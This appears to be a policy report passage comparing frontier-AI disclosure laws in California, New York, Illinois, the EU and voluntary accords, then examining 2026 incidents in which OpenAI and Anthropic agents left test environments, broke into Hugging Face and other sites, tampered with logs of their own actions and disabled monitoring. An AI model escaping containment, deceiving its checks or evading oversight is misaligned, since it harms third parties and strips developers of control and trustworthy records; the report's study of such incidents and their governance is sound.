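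Companies don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only their own staff use. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The law doesn't set how often the developer must assess this risk, so a developer that has made no new assessment may have nothing to summarise. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

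A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
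- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An agent that breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody may not trigger any duty to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the escape of OpenAI's models in July triggered no disclosure rule. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend it to models still in training. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that a tougher law could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The gap exists either way, and extending the law to training would not close it completely, because developers would still have to report only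 incidents that involve injury, catastrophe or deception.

Incident reports are confidential too. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report about them. Readers might learn that there were four incidents in a year, but not which companies had them.

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. They will seldom need to redact a rejected option, since the law doesn't require them to mention it.

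SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Larkfield's three bland sentences about "maintaining strong protections" probably wouldn't violate this rule, since each was defensible and none was about catastrophic risk.

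Whistleblower protections may reveal more about trade-offs than the published documents, because the people who lose an internal argument know what the alternative was. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, or use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

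The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention journalists. To use it, Larkfield's head of safety would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the early release created a catastrophic danger or broke the law, not just a disagreement with the chief executive about how much risk was acceptable.

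Only the attorney general can seek the fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large tier and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Larkfield expected about $40 million from releasing its agent four weeks early, so a single fine would not have changed its decision, though bad publicity or several violations at once might have.

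SB 53 therefore requires a developer to describe its policy and summarise its results. It does not require the developer to reveal the trade-off.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That version copies most of SB 53 almost word for word, including both thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the contents of the transparency report and the grounds for redaction.

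The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in most of the ways they differ. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects in its framework, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or knowing enough to reasonably believe so. As in California, it sends confidential summaries on internal use every three months, but it needs the regulator's agreement to any other schedule. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the act has no section on whistleblowers, so an employee in New York would have to rely on other laws.

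A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it. These developers must also file a statement that names their main owners and the people the regulator can contact. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

The New York office's power to make rules could matter most for safety trade-offs. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. New York's regulator could, for example, propose that developers name the main safer option they rejected in every transparency report. Companies might challenge such a rule in court as going beyond the act or as compelled speech, but New York could try it without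 passing another law. Until it adopts such a rule, the RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers to describe policies and results.

Illinois took a different approach by requiring annual audits, the best-known feature of its AI safety act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework begin a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from transparency to independent verification.

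The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely follows California's law in its rules on published documents, thresholds, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers. Its 72-hour deadline and fines match New York's. It adds a new requirement that large developers hire a third-party auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

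The auditor then writes a report on whether the company substantially complied with the law. The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads the full report.

The duty to explain deviations could expose a real trade-off. Suppose Larkfield's framework had promised full monitoring of every new agent from the day of release. The auditor would have had to report that Larkfield ran the monitor on half its budget for four weeks to avoid a delay. Readers would have learned what Larkfield chose, what it rejected and at least part of the reason. If the framework had promised only "effective monitoring", the auditor might have found no deviation. The Illinois law can therefore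 reveal only trade-offs in which a company broke its own policy. Since audits are annual, a trade-off could be more than a year old by the time the report appears.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws and gives officials much more information than it gives the public. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear whether they cover models that never leave the company.

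These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act states them briefly, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way.

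Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of adopting it. They must normally also submit a "Model Report" by the time they put a model on the market. In it, the developer justifies its view that the remaining risks are acceptable and describes its safety margin. It must also identify conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and explain how it decided to go ahead.

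Several lines of Larkfield's specimen disclosure would fit here, such as the evidence, the decision-maker and what would reverse the decision. The developer would not have to include the rejected option, because it can justify a risk as acceptable without mentioning that four more weeks would have reduced it. The AI Office could still find out, because the Act lets the Commission request further information and run its own evaluations of a model.

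The public sees far less, because signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company that considers publication unnecessary can therefore argue against it. Signatories may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken a safeguard. The Act requires a public summary of the content used to train each model, but this mainly concerns copyright and data and does not cover monitoring or delays. Officials who receive confidential material have a legal duty to protect it.

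Incident reports under the Code also go to officials, and their deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt, so the Code covers some events that California's definition does not.

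Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The Commission can also require safeguards or restrict a model's sale. It may soon use these powers for the first time, since Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

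A developer in the EU must justify to officials the risk it accepted, which is more than any American state requires. It does not have to tell them what else it could have done, and it has to tell the public very little.

### Voluntary commitments

Most of the frameworks that these laws regulate began as voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

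The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". On paper this is more demanding than the state laws, which let a company redact a trade secret however useful it would be to the public. But each company judges that balance itself, and the commitments provide no penalty and no body to hear complaints.

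The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that outsiders can do little about a suspected breach. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model before publishing adequate safety information. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

The quality of the frameworks varies widely. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve documents would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would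 pause development.

These scores reflect one group's idea of good practice, and companies have since revised some of the documents. The missing numbers are still a serious defect because they make trade-offs harder to judge. If a developer promised to keep the chance of a serious incident within a stated limit, outsiders could compare each release with that limit. Without one, a developer can describe almost any release as consistent with its framework. California has made it illegal for companies to violate these documents, but they often contain few commitments definite enough to enforce.

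The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on September 29, 2026. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

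*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary and lists its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to receive the reviewers' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

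IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a promise that these steps will give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditors report to the board, so a director might well learn of a rejected safeguard, but the public would have to take the director's word that the company had chosen sensibly. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility that Congress will later make its terms law.

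The table compares the six sets of rules. The last column concerns the main safer option that a developer considered and refused.

| Rules | What the public sees | What officials see | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fine | Must the developer reveal the refused option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | Summaries on internal use, and incident reports | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
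| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No, but the regulator could propose it |
| Illinois (from January 2027, with audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus the same redacted report | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if refusing it broke the law or the company's own framework, and then perhaps only in part |
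| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries where necessary, and a summary of training content | Full framework, full Model Report and incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but officials can ask |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Framework, and how the company carries it out | More detail "as appropriate" | None | None | No |
| White House Accord (2026) | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | None | None | No |

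All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### An alleged breach: GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 tested what happens when a company's safety framework is unclear. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and wrote in its report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

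The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had broken this framework and therefore violated SB 53. The group argued that the framework required a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment as well as against misuse by customers. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release.

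OpenAI rejected this reading, according to Fortune (2026), but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the model's safety report, where it had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown the second ability. In the same report, OpenAI advertised the model's skill at "long-running tasks", which helps explain why critics were unconvinced, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong.

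Fortune (2026) reported that in late July, after the Hugging Face incident, experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models in large-scale internal use.

SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, which weakens OpenAI's defence. A court would have to decide what the ambiguous sentence in the framework meant, and OpenAI would argue for the meaning that suited it. Where OpenAI clarified the sentence also matters. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification, but if it only explains an old sentence in a system card, it can argue that it changed nothing.

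The Midas Project alleges in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* a wider pattern in which commitments "give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The group campaigns on this subject, so its list of breaches needs checking case by case. It also complains that companies write the standards by which others judge them, which is plainly true of SB 53.

The affair revealed more about the trade-off than the law required. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had released the model without certain safeguards and why it considered them unnecessary, but not how much time or computing power the safeguards would have taken.

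### The gap in US federal law

No US federal statute specifically covers what frontier developers must disclose. A September 2026 explainer from CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, lists general laws that might apply after something goes wrong. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its safeguards.

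These laws protect investors, customers and people whose data leaks, but they do little for third parties who could be harmed by an AI accident. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and no investor stood to lose money. It has even less reason to disclose that it considered a safer design and chose another.

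The federal government can learn some of this through agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models. But the public gains little from tests whose standards it can't read. In September a coalition asked the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models. The coalition argues in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needs the framework to write a law and that the public must be able to oversee the reviewers.

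In July 2025 Anthropic published a transparency proposal that federal or state lawmakers could adopt. It would require only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, and would make it illegal for them to lie about compliance. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has much the same structure. Under both, a company would have to describe its safeguards but would not have to name the better ones it turned down.

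The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power goes well beyond disclosure, and no American state law described here includes a similar one.

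As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on what developers disclose about risk, how outsiders audit them or when they report incidents. The laws in California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with these subjects. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would then remain in force. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

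The change would matter a great deal to Illinois because its audits could continue if they were stricter than the federal ones. But a court might struggle to rank two laws if one sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and the other requires a more detailed report. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the related question of who would decide which law is "more protective".

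At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. This argument is rather weak for frontier disclosure, because the three state laws share most of their wording and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

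The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some of these laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

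Other proposals would require more disclosure of failures. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers promptly report loss of control over an agent, dangerous cyber capabilities, and failure of a critical safeguard. These reports could cover cases where nobody was hurt. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

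The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Trump can still veto what they pass, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. None of the federal proposals, as their sponsors and these accounts describe them, would require a developer to name the safer option it rejected.

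## Did disclosure rules bring out the facts about the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU's disclosure rules for almost a year. As far as outsiders can tell, the public learned nothing about the break-in through either law. The facts came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, journalists and outside researchers, and later from a state investigation under much older laws.

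### Who noticed, and who told whom?

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI found that the agent ran on one of its own models.

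Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage. The leaders in charge don't know about the message board. |
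| By July 8 | OpenAI rebuilds the affected service and restarts its hacking tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff reveal at a security conference that the activity leading up to the attack began in May. |
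| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly about a day after it made the connection. The longer delay was the eight days between the first break-in and the alert. If SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports had applied and run from July 20, it would have expired on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident.

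In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) left out this delay. It wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" but didn't say when. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected the intrusion while it was happening. Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and gone public. According to CTech, OpenAI replied that the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. OpenAI's own August timeline supports Reuters on the order of events, because it dates the alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

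OpenAI also revised its explanation of what the agents were trying to do. In July it wrote that they were looking for the answers to a test. By August it had found that most already had the answers but kept going because they wrongly believed the test's automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary, so this was an ordinary correction. But a law that required only one early report would have left officials with the wrong explanation.

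The August account reveals part of a safety trade-off. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within days of the outage, when it could have waited until it understood what its agents had been doing. Outsiders don't know who made that decision, whether anyone argued for waiting, or what work a longer stop would have delayed. METR and Redwood could not supply these details. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew.

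### What prompted the other disclosures?

Anthropic searched its test records because of OpenAI's announcement, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests in recent months (Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026)). A "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator had left the models connected to the internet, and they stole login credentials and uploaded malware (Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026)).

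The companies that Anthropic's models hacked had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. That makes its disclosure better evidence of voluntary openness than OpenAI's, which came after the victim had involved the FBI. But Anthropic already had the records and reviewed them only after a competitor's embarrassment. At least some of the affected organisations did not learn what had happened until months after the earliest activity.

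In late July, KQED warned in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean they had no such incidents to report. By August 10, Meta and British government researchers had disclosed cases of their own, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| What the public learned | When it happened | When it became public | What prompted the disclosure |
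|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | The victim |
| The agent was OpenAI's | July 11–13 | July 21 | OpenAI's choice, after the victim's announcement |
| Anthropic's models had hacked three companies | Earlier in 2026 | July 30 | Anthropic's choice, after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI was investigating further escapes | Earlier in 2026 | July 31 | Journalists with unnamed sources |
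| An OpenAI team had seen warning signs | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI's choice |
| OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website | May | September 4 | Journalists |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could disable monitoring | Unclear | Early October | OpenAI's choice |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | During testing, dates unclear | November 16 | State investigators |

"Choice" here means only that no known legal duty required the disclosure. By late July OpenAI was under pressure from customers, security researchers and politicians, and nobody can know how much it would have published without that pressure.

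AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The German case took at least three months to come out. Reuters also found that agents had left data for one another on a high-school teacher's chemistry site and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing cases according to their severity and impact on third parties. That order is sensible for an investigation, but small victims like the teacher may wait a long time for an explanation.

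These victims depend on the developer because it holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in its own systems and still couldn't tell who was behind them.

### Did SB 53 cover the break-in?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the legal answer is less certain. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or enormous damage, so they don't apply. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions.

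The first condition is that the model must have used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena could not tell in July whether the agents had hidden anything. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, which makes it much easier to argue that this condition was met. OpenAI could still argue that the deception was aimed at a test's scorer, and that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

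To count under the law, the deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it wanted its models to deceive it or attack a real company.

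Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. A month later, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The state could use that statement to argue that the incident meets this condition.

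The case for treating the break-in as reportable was therefore stronger at the end of August than when Snow spoke, but his office did not publicly change its position. In September it told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

No report from OpenAI to the office is publicly known, but such reports are confidential, so one could exist. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say which ones. Officials elsewhere seem to have known little more than what the press had reported. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general demanded answers in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) and introduced their account of the tests with the words "Based on public reporting".

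A mandatory report would not have helped much. Arnold and Llerena write that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and OpenAI's first blog post already contained more. They also point out that a company has to report an incident only if it involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but officials often need the report to find out whether it did.

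They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous capabilities or expose a security failure, even if nobody is hurt. Developers could send a short notice first and a full report after the emergency. They would also give officials power to investigate, because no reporting form can cover every important question in advance. In July they listed some of the questions that outsiders needed answered about Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report answered several, such as how long the company took to notice and whether there had been earlier signs. It left out the instructions that researchers had given the agents, an omission Forlini singled out. Without seeing them, outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI's instructions pushed the agents towards breaking the rules.

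Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. OpenAI's proposal for amending SB 53 is narrower. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked that developers be required to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address the main failure in July, which was that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models closely enough. But the quoted wording doesn't mention reporting such conduct to anyone. It also might not cover the German website incident, unless the agents there could have reached confidential information.

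### OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents

On September 16, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This goes further than SB 53, under which doubt about an incident's significance is a reason not to report it. But OpenAI decides what to publish and when, and it faces no fine under SB 53 for omitting an incident the law doesn't cover.

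The framework faced a test later in September, when a research model reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitors caught that breach within minutes, down from eight days. The public learned about the failure even though it apparently had no outside victim who could have revealed it, which counts in the framework's favour. However, the public seems to have learned about it only after the resulting pause was over.

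OpenAI's decision not to publish the total number of incidents is harder to justify. California alleges that the company told the attorney general of more than 80 losses of control, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was higher than the number it had made public. OpenAI could have published a running total and noted how many cases remained open, even if it was still investigating some of them and withholding details of unrepaired weaknesses that could help attackers.

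### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. No court has ruled on any of his allegations.

The lawsuit centres on an alleged safety trade-off. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The complaint, quoted in Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state also alleges that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security couldn't reliably contain them.

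The state's claims are about OpenAI's priorities. In the passages quoted in news reports, the state doesn't identify a particular safeguard that OpenAI rejected or estimate how much time rejecting it saved. The restart of testing in early July would be an obvious place to look for these details.

The figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told the attorney general, and IBTimes UK cautions in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody, but others were plainly serious if the allegations are true. In June, for example, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

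Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. He also accuses it of thwarting his investigation by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

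OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In an email quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report, its stronger safeguards and its new framework, and wrote that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He is right that other companies have had similar incidents, but the charge about the subpoenas depends on what OpenAI gave the state.

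Press accounts give two legal grounds for the suit, and neither is specific to AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. None of the accounts mentions SB 53, the state's new AI law, as a basis for the suit, so it evidently isn't central to the case. The 31 pages may still refer to it, since a claim of "unlawful" business practices can rest on a breach of another statute.

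The older laws are easier to apply to these facts. Consumer protection law covers misleading claims about safety in general, which SB 53's narrower ban does not, and it doesn't require the state to prove that an incident threatened mass casualties. Alabama took the same route in August, when it subpoenaed OpenAI under its law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

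To support the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court that took up this argument would have to weigh the two itself, and the state could demand OpenAI's internal records of the safer options it considered. The lawsuit could therefore reveal facts that no disclosure law requires OpenAI to publish, unless the parties settle first or the court seals the documents.

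But consumer protection law is poorly suited to getting information, because it punishes misleading statements but doesn't generally oblige a company to announce its accidents. Bonta drew partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report about agents that disabled monitoring and its November study of monitorability. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

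The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. That is less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

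### The planned European investigations

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, the Commission had already asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. If it had to ask three months after the break-in, it probably hadn't received a full account through the EU's reporting rules.

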